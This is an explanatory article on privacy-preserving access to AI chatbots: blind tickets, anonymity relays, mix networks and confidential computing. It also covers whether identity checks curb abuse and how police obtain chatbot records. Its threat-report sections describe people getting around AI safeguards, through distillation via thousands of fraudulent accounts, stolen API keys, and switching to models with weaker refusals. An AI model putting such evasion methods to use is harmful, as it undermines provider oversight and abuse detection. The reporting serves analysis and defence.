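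According to PPC Land's *Brave Origin strips AI rewards and VPN for privacy purists*, a customer who buys Origin, a paid version of the Brave browser, receives a blinded token. The browser unblinds the token and presents it at startup to prove the purchase without revealing to Brave who made it.

Leo, the chatbot in Brave's browser, has a paid tier that uses unlinkable tokens instead of account logins, according to a reply in *Someday*, a thread on Brave's community forum. According to the same reply, each device gets its own tokens and the subscription does not sync, so someone with a laptop and a phone has to buy it twice. If that is right, the design has a real drawback, because a company that deliberately avoids knowing which devices belong to a customer can't easily give that customer one subscription for all of them.

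### Open Anonymity's tickets

Ken Liu and Erik Chi's project, Open Anonymity, applies blind signatures to every step from payment to prompt. On Brave's podcast, Liu said the layer between the user and the model must have access to neither the user's identity nor her prompts. Otherwise that layer becomes a new place where everyone's information accumulates, which is the problem with an ordinary proxy.

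Open Anonymity has published a small reference version of its server, which it calls a station. If Joan used it, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. Joan pays for access. Her device creates random tickets and blinds them, and a ticket issuer signs them. The issuer may know who paid, but it does not see the finished tickets.
2. When Joan wants to chat, her device unblinds some tickets and gives them to a station.
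3. The station checks the signatures and obtains a fresh, short-lived API key from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one service. It gives the key to Joan's device.
4. Joan's device sends her prompt directly to OpenRouter with that key, and OpenRouter passes it to the company running the model.

OpenRouter charges the station's operator for Joan's use of the model, so it never handles her payment, and the station never handles her prompt. Her device gets a new key for each conversation, so her conversations share no account or key. Messages within one conversation remain linked, because a chatbot needs the earlier messages to continue it.

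The blind signature does not hide Joan's IP address. OpenRouter receives it with the prompt unless she connects through a VPN, Tor or some other relay. The design also assumes that the organisations involved do not pool their records. The table shows what they could work out if they pooled them and Joan used no relay.

| Who compares records | What they could link | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
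| Ticket issuer and station | A purchase and a later use of tickets, if the IP address or time gives Joan away | Her prompts |
| Station and OpenRouter | The tickets, the key and the prompts sent with that key | The payment record |
| OpenRouter and the company running the model | The prompts, the key and her IP address | The payment record |
| Issuer, station and OpenRouter | The payment and the prompts, if the IP address or time gives Joan away | A match from the tickets themselves |

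The top row matters because the reference station can issue tickets as well as redeem them, so one operator could hold both sets of records without colluding with anybody. If Joan buys tickets at 23:10 and redeems one from the same address at 23:12, the operator can make a good guess that the ticket is hers without breaking the signature. She would be safer buying tickets in advance and using them from another network address, though she would still need other customers to be using tickets so that the operator couldn't single her out.

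A dishonest issuer could also sign Joan's tickets with a key that it uses for nobody else. Her tickets would look valid to her, but the issuer would recognise them when she used them. The reference station publishes the issuer's public key, which helps only if users or outside auditors check that everyone receives the same one.

These precautions don't help when the prompt itself identifies its author. On Brave's podcast, Liu suggested using a "secretary", a model with full access to the user's personal information that runs on her own device or on sealed hardware. The secretary would answer most personal questions itself and send only the hard ones to a larger model, with as little context as possible. If Joan asked whether she could afford to leave her job, it might analyze her bank statements locally and send the larger model only a general question about pension rules. This would be more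 convenient for Joan than editing every prompt, but the secretary would have to reliably detect details that could identify her.

### Relay, an age check that hides the website

In July 2026, Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, described how the same idea could work for age checks. In an ordinary check, the verification company sees the user's document and knows which business asked for it, so it could compile a list of the age-restricted services each person uses. Persona's design, Relay, addresses this problem. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) sets out four stages. Suppose a chatbot provider used Relay to check Joan's age.

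1. The provider identifies itself to Persona and sends a blinded token. Persona signs the token and records a charge to the provider.
2. The provider opens a session with Persona through Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that sends messages through a relay. The relay knows where a message came from but cannot read it, and Persona can read it but does not learn where it came from. The provider includes an encryption key for the result.
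3. Joan shows Persona her document or takes a selfie, and Persona works out whether she is over 18.
4. The provider presents the unblinded token, again through Oblivious HTTP. Persona checks that the token is genuine and unused, then returns an encrypted answer that only the provider can read.

Persona knows that Joan took an age check and that the chatbot provider bought one, but the design is meant to stop it from connecting the two. The provider learns that she is over 18 and how Persona checked, but does not receive her name, date of birth or passport. China's network ID also keeps identity details from companies by default, but the ministry would normally know through its platform which service requested a check. Relay shows that a verifier can get paid for its checks without knowing which service requested each one.

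Relay still requires Joan to show Persona her face or document. She also isn't anonymous to the chatbot provider, which still has her account and can now mark it as belonging to an adult. If Persona and the provider both handed over their records of the same session, an investigator could probably link her name to the account. Timing might also expose her if the provider bought a token each time a user needed a check. Buying many tokens in advance would help prevent this.

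All of these details come from the vendor, Persona. It says it is releasing the code so others can examine it, which is better than asking for blind trust. But it names no AI provider that uses Relay and gives no figures for cost, speed or adoption. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages describe Persona's ordinary checks.

### Volunteers and mix networks

Open Anonymity and Relay need a company to issue or accept blind tokens. *ProxyGPT*, the source of the earlier measure of anonymity, is designed to work with existing chatbots without their providers' cooperation. Pham and colleagues recruit volunteers whose browsers submit other people's prompts to chatbots and return the answers, so the chatbot provider sees the volunteer's account and network address instead of the user's. The system also supports payment in anonymous electronic cash and lets users check that an answer came from the chatbot.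 The prototype is slower than using a chatbot directly.

The volunteer has to be able to read the prompt to submit it, so Joan would reveal her question to a stranger, though not her name. The volunteer also takes a risk. If a user asks how to make a poison, the provider may flag the volunteer's account, and police who follow the records will go to the volunteer's house instead of the user's. This risk could make it hard to recruit enough volunteers.

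A mix network gives stronger protection against someone watching the network. It sends messages, mixed with dummy ones, through several computers that delay and shuffle them so an observer can't match what goes in with what comes out. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) describes Funion, a system that runs AI models behind such a network.

A Funion user first leaves her prompt in an online storage box with a random-looking address. She then sends a computing service permission to read that box and to write to a second one. The service collects the prompt through the network, runs the model and leaves the answer in the second box, which she opens later. Each message waits at each mixing computer for a random time *x*, drawn from the distribution

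$$f(x) = \lambda e^{-\lambda x}, \quad x \geq 0$$

where *λ* sets the average delay. With this distribution, a message that has already waited ten seconds is no more likely to leave in the next second than one that has just arrived. An observer therefore can't assume that messages leave in the order they came. Funion also rounds the time that the model takes into a few public categories, because a long calculation might otherwise reveal a long prompt.

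Liao considers the extra delay and network traffic acceptable, but bases this on a theoretical estimate for one model, Llama-3-70B, not on a service with real users. The computing service can also read what it processes, a problem Liao leaves to future work. Funion probably gives Joan more protection than she needs for her question about pensions. It makes more sense for the activist, whose government may be able to watch the whole network.

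### Hiding the text as well

With proxies, tickets and mix networks, somebody can still read the prompt. In *SharedRequest*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to hide the sensitive part of the prompt among decoys. Suppose a user asks for career advice for someone in cybersecurity. An intermediary groups her request with similar ones and adds versions that mention other occupations. Encryption keeps the intermediary from learning which occupation is hers. The AI provider sees the shuffled batch but does not know which versions are real or who sent them.

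Decoys cost money because the provider has to answer them too. Sharing them among many users cut query costs to as little as about a fifth of the cost with separate decoys for each user. A prompt with four private details, each with five plausible values, has 625 possible combinations. By Mai and colleagues' formula, 27 random combinations are enough for a 95 per cent chance that every value appears at least once. The basic version assumes that the intermediary and the provider do not collude. The method also suits short questions with a few replaceable details much better than an hour-long therapy conversation.

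Confidential computing protects the whole text. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep out even the company operating the machine. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and only the sealed environment has the key to decrypt it. The environment has to decrypt the prompt because the cryptographic methods mentioned earlier are not yet practical at the scale AI services need, according to *Confidential Inference Paper*, published on Anthropic's website.

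The user's device must verify that it is sending the prompt to a sealed environment rather than an ordinary server. To make this possible, the processor provides an attestation, which is a signed statement about the hardware and the software running on it. In Cohere's version, a program on the customer's machine checks the statement against certificates from the chip makers before it trusts the encryption key and encrypts the request. Cohere's other computers can pass the request along but cannot read it.

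The software for this is still fairly new. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a prototype that protects a chat all the way from a user's computer to a sealed graphics chip in the cloud. The researchers built it because they found no ready-made code that did this.

Outside tests suggest that users should check these systems rather than rely on the label. amiller's *Is private inference real yet?* lists checks on several services and marks entries for two of them, RedPill and Tinfoil, with a "gap". One RedPill entry passed five checks and failed another. Tinfoil's entry for the model gpt-oss-120b shows no results for individual checks, so its "gap" may mean only that the test was incomplete.

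Even a system that passes every check depends on the chip makers. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines Venice's most private mode, for which Bednar wrote software that encrypts prompts on the user's machine. He warns that a security bug in a processor can make its attestations worthless until the manufacturer fixes it. A manufacturer could also give an AI service the means to sign false statements, but he thinks Intel would never risk its reputation to help a company as small as Venice. His argument is persuasive about Venice, but a government could put far more pressure on Intel.

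Confidential computing does not by itself hide the account, while tickets hide the payer but leave the text readable. Tinfoil (2025) argues that Oblivious HTTP is often the wrong tool for AI privacy because it was designed to separate a user's identity from her requests. Tinfoil sells confidential computing and so has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound for a user whose prompts identify her.

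OpenGradient's *Private Inference* combines the two approaches. A relay receives the encrypted prompt but cannot read it, and a sealed environment decrypts the prompt. But the company's example uses OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI does not let others run that model, so the sealed environment presumably has to forward the prompt to a computer where OpenAI or its cloud partner can read it.

Duck.ai's users face the same choice. DuckDuckGo sends prompts for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, to sealed hardware at Tinfoil, and says Tinfoil cannot see them. If Joan chooses Claude or one of OpenAI's latest models instead, the company running the model can read what she writes, so her privacy depends on how well the proxy hides her identity and how little she reveals in the prompt.

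## Does identifying users reduce abuse?

Proxies and blind tickets hide a user's identity from the AI provider. How much this helps abusers depends on how much identifying users prevents abuse. Identification could deter misuse, keep banned users from returning, or help investigators find culprits.

An identification rule can deter abuse, make abusers easier to trace, or make it harder for them to open new accounts, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A determined fraudster may ignore the risk of arrest but struggle to get a second account. A drunk man who insults a politician under his own name is easy to trace, but the rule evidently didn't deter him.

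The effects on deterrence, bans and investigations each need separate evidence. If identity checks deter people, abuse should fall after a service introduces them, compared with a similar service that has no checks, and the same people should not move their abuse elsewhere. Evidence on bans should show how many banned users return, how soon, and how much money or effort that takes. Measuring the effect on investigations would require counting the cases in which an identity record led to a culprit whom phone, payment and network records could not have exposed. The best data are about deterrence, and they come from comment sections and forums rather than chatbots.

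### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea first required identity checks on election websites, under a 2004 amendment described in the article *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. In 2007 it extended the requirement to large websites in general, after several cases of anonymous posters exposing and attacking private individuals.

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), an unofficial translation of its 2012 ruling, states that the rule initially covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of service, which raised the number of websites covered from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009.

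These sites had to verify everyone who posted and keep the identity record until six months after the post was removed. Most relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as the user's name and resident registration number (a national ID). Users could still post under a nickname, so the rule made them identifiable to the site and the police but not to other readers.

Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared swearing on two political forums before and after the real-name rule took effect in July 2007. One forum belonged to a major portal and used nicknames. The other belonged to a newspaper and already displayed real names. Cho and Kim searched the posts for 34 swear words. They also examined the same months of 2006, when there was no rule, to see how much swearing might have changed anyway.

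| Share of posts with swear words | Before late July | After late July |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 60 days each side, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 60 days each side, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Nickname forum, six months each side, 2007 | 5.58% | 3.26% |
| Nickname forum, six months each side, 2006 | about 5.6% | 7.21% |
| Real-name forum, 60 days each side, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 60 days each side, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

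(For the "about 5.6%", the paper prints 3.26 per cent, which seems to be a copying error. The figure here comes from the paper's own counts.)

Subtracting the 2006 change from the 2007 change gives a rough estimate of the rule's effect over 60 days on the nickname forum:

$$(3.71 - 5.16) - (6.68 - 5.95) = -2.18 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is a substantial fall from about 5 per cent. Slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians, also became less common on that forum. On the newspaper's forum, where the rule changed little, the share of posts with swearing stayed almost the same in 2007.

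However, the rule may not have made most of these people easier to identify. Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that most large Korean websites already verified users at sign-up, and that existing subscribers had to do nothing new. If so, the fall came largely from reminding people that the authorities could trace them. A rule that identified people for the first time might have a larger effect, or the effect of a reminder might wear off.

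The six-month period also overlaps with the presidential election of December 2007. Posting on the nickname forum more than doubled, so the number of posts with swearing rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month even though their share fell.

Users who already swore don't seem to have sworn less after the rule, either. Cho and Kim followed 199 users who had sworn in the month before it, and about 32 per cent swore again in the month after, compared with 30 per cent for the same period in 2006. In a more detailed model, the least active of these users became less likely to swear again and the most active became more likely. A good deal of the overall fall therefore probably came from a change in who was posting.

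The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator that enforced the rule, found an even smaller effect in its own study, with malicious comments falling by only 0.9 per cent, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2012).

### Studies that found the opposite

*The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) found more abuse on sites that checked identities. It covered 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two-week campaign before the April 2012 general election. The regulator had already announced that it would repeal the rule, and 21 of the sites had stopped verifying users. Abusive words appeared in 18.1 per cent of comments on the five sites that still checked and 11.5 per cent on the others. The gap was still about six percentage points after Cho and Kwon matched commenters by how much they wrote and whether they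 used a social-media account.

This is weak evidence that checks cause abuse, because the sites chose whether to continue the checks, and a site with angrier readers had more reason to do so. Cho and Kwon assume that sites fell into the two groups at random, but matching individual commenters cannot correct for differences between the sites, and five sites is a small sample.

Their other, more useful result is that people who logged in through a social-media account, which let readers see their profile, used abusive words in 10.7 per cent of comments, against 17.0 per cent for everyone else. These users also chose their login method, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose that method. But people plausibly care more about what their friends see than about a record the police might one day request. If so, the result has little bearing on private chatbot conversations,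 which have no audience.

Studies of China's real-name rules also disagree. Li and Hui examined 1.9 million posts on three forums around the introduction of a real-name policy in June 2017, and found that piracy fell very briefly, then rose in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment platforms that introduced verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the one that verified its users. The results may differ because an investor giving share tips can have a reputation to protect, unlike someone sharing a pirated film.

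### Why the court struck the rule down

The Constitutional Court of Korea ruled unanimously against the law on 23 August 2012. It accepted that preventing defamation and illegal posts was a legitimate aim, and that making people traceable was a sensible way to pursue it. It also rejected the claim that identity checks were censorship, because they applied whatever a post said.

The court rejected the rule because the state had less intrusive options. Police could usually trace an offender through an IP address, websites could remove or block illegal posts, and victims could seek compensation. Offenders might avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but they could also get past an identity check with someone else's name and registration number. The court also objected that a website might keep identity records indefinitely if a post stayed online, which increased the risk of leaks.

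The judges then weighed the harm against the benefit. They thought many people would stay silent rather than post under a traceable identity, and noted that foreigners without a registration number could not post at all. As for the benefit, the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users could leave for foreign websites. The regulator did not apply the rule to social networks, and *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), a survey of internet freedom, confirms that Facebook and Twitter were exempt. YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for users whose country setting was Korea, according to *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), an account by the Korean digital-rights group Open Net.

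In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### How AI companies find abusive accounts

Online insults are often impulsive, but someone who uses a chatbot to break into a company's network has usually planned it. That person is less likely to be deterred by having to register a name and more likely to arrange a false one. The Korean results may therefore overstate how well identification would deter serious misuse of AI.

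The closest evidence on AI comes from the threat reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse they have stopped. These reports give some idea of how companies recognise abusive accounts, but they do not show how common abuse is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as notable rather than typical.

Providers can often find evidence of abuse in users' prompts. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research meant to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated further because the application also mentioned a military research institute, a detail it learned from the user's text rather than from a registration form. It found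 a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it.

OpenAI has also learned about abuse from what users told ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running fake social-media accounts who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. Those work reports explained how they tried to seem credible and what they knew about platforms' detection systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT with activity they found online.

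Network data and times of use also help detect abuse. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Neither report makes clear which clue first drew OpenAI's attention.

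Payment records and request metadata can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It linked other accounts to Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, because their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

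Leads also come from sources outside the company, including intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it found them through automated safeguards and investigations.

None of the cases above began with an identity document. This is partly because few users have shown one, and partly because a check that turns an abuser away leaves no misuse to report. Still, the companies found these accounts without relying on verified names. When Anthropic asks for ID, it often already has reason to suspect the user, such as signs that someone is reselling access.

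Verified names might be more useful after the company has found the abuse. Yet Anthropic identified two members of a hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and learned that one was applying for a job at a Chinese security company. It does not explain how it learned this, though people often tell chatbots about their job applications. A passport check would have given Anthropic the students' legal names, but American police could not have arrested them in China. A verified identity is more useful when the suspect lives somewhere the police can and will act on it.

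### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Identity checks should help most against people who need many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Together the accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

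By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave separate totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
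| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one 10-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused firms and uses the findings to argue for export controls. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that the three companies named in February had not responded when it published its article. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

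Resellers opened many of these accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. If every account had required a different living person with a genuine document, assembling 24,000 accounts would have been much slower and more expensive. This is a good argument for identity checks, though it depends on limiting each person to one account rather than on knowing anyone's name.

The argument that identifying users reduces abuse does not apply when the abuser uses someone else's account. Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely through stolen API keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one of their victims. The key's owner would have passed any identity check, and the account records would have led the police to that victim.

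Some abusers don't need an account. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Identity checks also fail on a large scale. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated had built up a stock of already verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

Bans have not kept organised groups out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, the operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions registered to new identities. When Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

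Alibaba's campaign, the largest distillation attack Anthropic had measured, continued after Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. The campaign might have been larger without the checks, but checking only some accounts was evidently not enough to stop an organisation with money, staff and a network of resellers. Selective checks may work better against a lone user, who would have to borrow a relative's passport to get around them.

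### When abusers can go elsewhere

An identity check on one service may send abusers to another. The easiest way to avoid checks is to use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. People can run it on their own computers without an account, and the developer can't ban them or see what they type. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users would have to rent it, and a rental company could still ask for identification.

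Abusers already move between hosted services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after earlier misuse and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

Anthropic gives clearer examples, although refusals rather than identity checks drove the abusers away. The biology platform's developer used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker.

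A barrier that drives abusers elsewhere can still be useful if they end up with a worse tool. One researcher trying to make bird flu spread between mammals used only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the company's classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help. An identity check could reduce harm in the same way if it pushed someone from a leading hosted model to a weaker open one.

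The value of an identity check therefore depends on how much better the hosted model is at the task than an open model. The difference is small for writing fake comments or translating scam messages, which modest models do well. A Chinese company that ran fake dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented women and men, but it used a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers. A passport check on every chatbot user would heavily burden people like Joan, while a scammer could continue with an open model.

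The gap between proprietary models and freely downloadable ones probably still matters for finding new software vulnerabilities, running long attacks with little supervision or planning advanced biological experiments. A criminal group that had broken into an AI vendor tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. People rarely go to that much trouble for something they could replace with a free download. The theft of API keys is weaker evidence of a gap, because it also saves thieves from paying for computing power.

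Anthropic warns that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards, and several of the companies it accuses of distillation publish open-weight models. An ability that Claude now offers only to users who show a passport could therefore be available in a downloadable model next year. A provider that requires identity checks for an ability should reconsider them once an open model has the same ability, because the checks will then mostly affect people who follow the rules.

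Driving abusers away also makes them harder for AI providers to detect. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya research because the researchers were using Claude. If they had run an open model in their own laboratory, no AI provider would have seen the grant application or been able to warn the authorities.

### What nobody has measured

No AI provider appears to have published its rate of abuse before and after it introduced identity checks. To measure their effect, a provider would have to apply the same detection methods to both periods, or introduce checks in some countries earlier than in others and compare the rates of abuse. Ban counts would not be enough, because a provider that improves its classifiers in the same month as it introduces checks will ban more people even if abuse falls.

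A provider could also run an experiment on accounts that look equally suspicious. It could ask a random half for ID and monitor the other half more closely, then count how many in each group misuse the service again or return under another account. It would also have to count the honest users who leave rather than show ID. To measure the benefit to investigators, it could record how often a verified name led police to a suspect they would not otherwise have identified, and how often it led them to a victim of identity theft instead.

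Anthropic may already have one of the most useful figures, the number of flagged users who passed an identity check and later lost their accounts for breaking its rules. If that number is high, many abusers are willing to identify themselves and keep breaking the rules.

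## Who obtains the identity records that providers hold?

Investigators usually obtain identity records through compelled disclosure, in which a court or an agency requires the provider to hand them over. A provider may also report a user to the police on its own initiative. Records can also leak, in which case nobody has weighed the reasons for releasing them.

### Names are easier to get than conversations

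In the United States, authorities need less justification to learn who holds an account than to read what that person wrote. They can usually get account details with a subpoena, a legal demand that often doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand. They need a search warrant to get the conversations, and a judge should grant one only for probable cause, which is roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime.

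Under its policy for government agencies, OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena, court order or warrant for "non-content" data, such as a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. It discloses prompts, answers and uploaded files only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The agency must also identify the account unambiguously and specify the period it wants to examine.

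A subpoena for Joan Petty's account would turn up only her false name and some leads for the police to follow. If she had verified her identity, that one subpoena might be enough to identify her. A passport record is presumably non-content, since it reveals nothing she asked the chatbot. It would therefore have weaker legal protection than even her trivial requests to the chatbot, although it identifies her most reliably.

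The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs access to customers' data at communications companies. Congress passed it long before chatbots existed, so it isn't obvious that typing to one counts as communicating. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated the data that a browser exchanges with a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of those communications. Prompts and chatbots' answers seem much the same.

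Federal agents seem to agree. One cited the Act in a 2025 application for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an application for someone's email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's, because it asks for "appropriate legal process" and lists a subpoena as one example.

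OpenAI and Anthropic say they notify users about a government request unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as an emergency. OpenAI promises to do so before it discloses anything, which gives the user a chance to challenge the request in court. If a gag order prevents this notice, the user has to rely on the company to object.

### A warrant that started from a prompt

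The first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data came from a child-abuse investigation. Homeland Security Investigations had been trying since 2019 to identify someone who helped run at least 15 abuse forums on Tor, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The suspect told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and pasted in some of his prompts and the answers.

The agency obtained a warrant for OpenAI's information about whoever had entered certain prompts. The conversations had nothing to do with abuse, but their text was distinctive enough to serve as an identifier. One began by asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Another had produced a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. OpenAI responded to the warrant with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Brewster (2025) reported the warrant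 in Forbes in October 2025, after a court in Maine unsealed it.

Accounts of the DHS warrant to OpenAI differ on whether the agency asked for the suspect's name. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reported that DHS had not requested identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, quotes Forbes as saying that DHS wanted information including names, addresses and payment data. Her version is probably right, since she also discusses the agent's supporting affidavit in detail.

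Gizmodo and heise online both report that agents identified him from remarks he made to an undercover agent. He had said that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan and that he was having medical examinations. Those details led the agents to a 36-year-old man who had worked at an American air base in Germany. OpenAI's records may have helped confirm that he wrote the messages, but they did not lead the agents to him.

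The warrant still shows that OpenAI could search for an account using the text of a conversation. Pfefferkorn considers this request properly narrow because it described one prompt and two long, specific answers that were very unlikely to match anyone else's. She worries that a company able to find one such account could also list every account used to enter a particular prompt. A request for everyone who had asked about the address of a burned house might identify the arsonist, along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

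Police have already made requests of this kind to Google. A geofence warrant asks for every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. After Google began complying, geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn takes the pattern to show that if a company keeps data, police will ask for it.

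The US Supreme Court ruled on one of these warrants on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from a credit union robbery in Virginia. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the court held that police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from a company. It left a lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant was reasonable. The ruling that this is a search should help chatbot users, since a year of prompts can reveal at least as much as a year of journeys. But the case was about location data, and Pfefferkorn predicted before the ruling that lawyers would argue for years over how it applied to AI.

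### The number of requests

OpenAI receives few requests for a company of its size, but the number is growing quickly.

| Requests OpenAI received | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports about 11 times as many requests for user data for early 2026 as OpenAI reported for late 2024. Requests for account details outnumber requests for conversations by more than four to one. This is partly because a subpoena for account details is easier to get than a warrant for conversations, but the gap also suggests that police often want the company to identify someone.

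In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests (65 per cent), 62 of 75 content requests (83 per cent) and one of ten emergency requests. The successful content requests covered 84 accounts, when ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users. The average user's risk of such disclosure was therefore very small, but some journalists and dissidents face a much higher risk.

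Anthropic reported much smaller numbers for the same six months. It received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of them. It received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. In another seven requests, agencies asked it only to preserve data while they sought legal authority to see it. Those six months were still the latest period listed when Anthropic updated *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) in July.

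These figures leave out most information about national security requests, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Both companies may have received none, or OpenAI may have received nearly as many national security requests as ordinary ones.

### Requests from other countries

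The law that protects a ChatGPT user's data depends on where the user lives. OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and most other users through an American one. The Irish company requires a court-authorised order under Irish law before disclosing user data, and OpenAI's policy makes no exception for names or email addresses. On paper, this protects a user's name better than the American company's rules, which require only a subpoena.

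A German detective who wanted a Berlin user's chats would normally have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence through its courts. The German authorities would send the request to Ireland, an Irish judge would authorise an order, and OpenAI's Irish company would respond to the order. British police would deal with the American company, because the United Kingdom is outside the European Economic Area. They could make a request under a treaty, or use an agreement under which the United States lets certain countries send orders directly to its companies.

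OpenAI also says it may answer a foreign order directly if the order is valid and binding on a company in the requesting country, and if complying is consistent with the law where OpenAI operates and with international human rights norms. These conditions would give OpenAI a reason to refuse a government that wanted to prosecute a man for asking about gay relationships. Users have to trust the company to apply them well, since it says only that it "may" disclose data.

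A request can fail because of delay even when the detective is legally entitled to the data. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, and international requests can take much longer. OpenAI's American company will preserve existing data for 90 days if an agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. If a detective waits for the treaty paperwork before asking, the data may already be gone.

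Chinese police investigating a DeepSeek user in Shanghai do not face these difficulties. The Cybersecurity Law, which requires providers to assist the police and state security agencies, does not set a higher standard for obtaining conversations than for obtaining account details.

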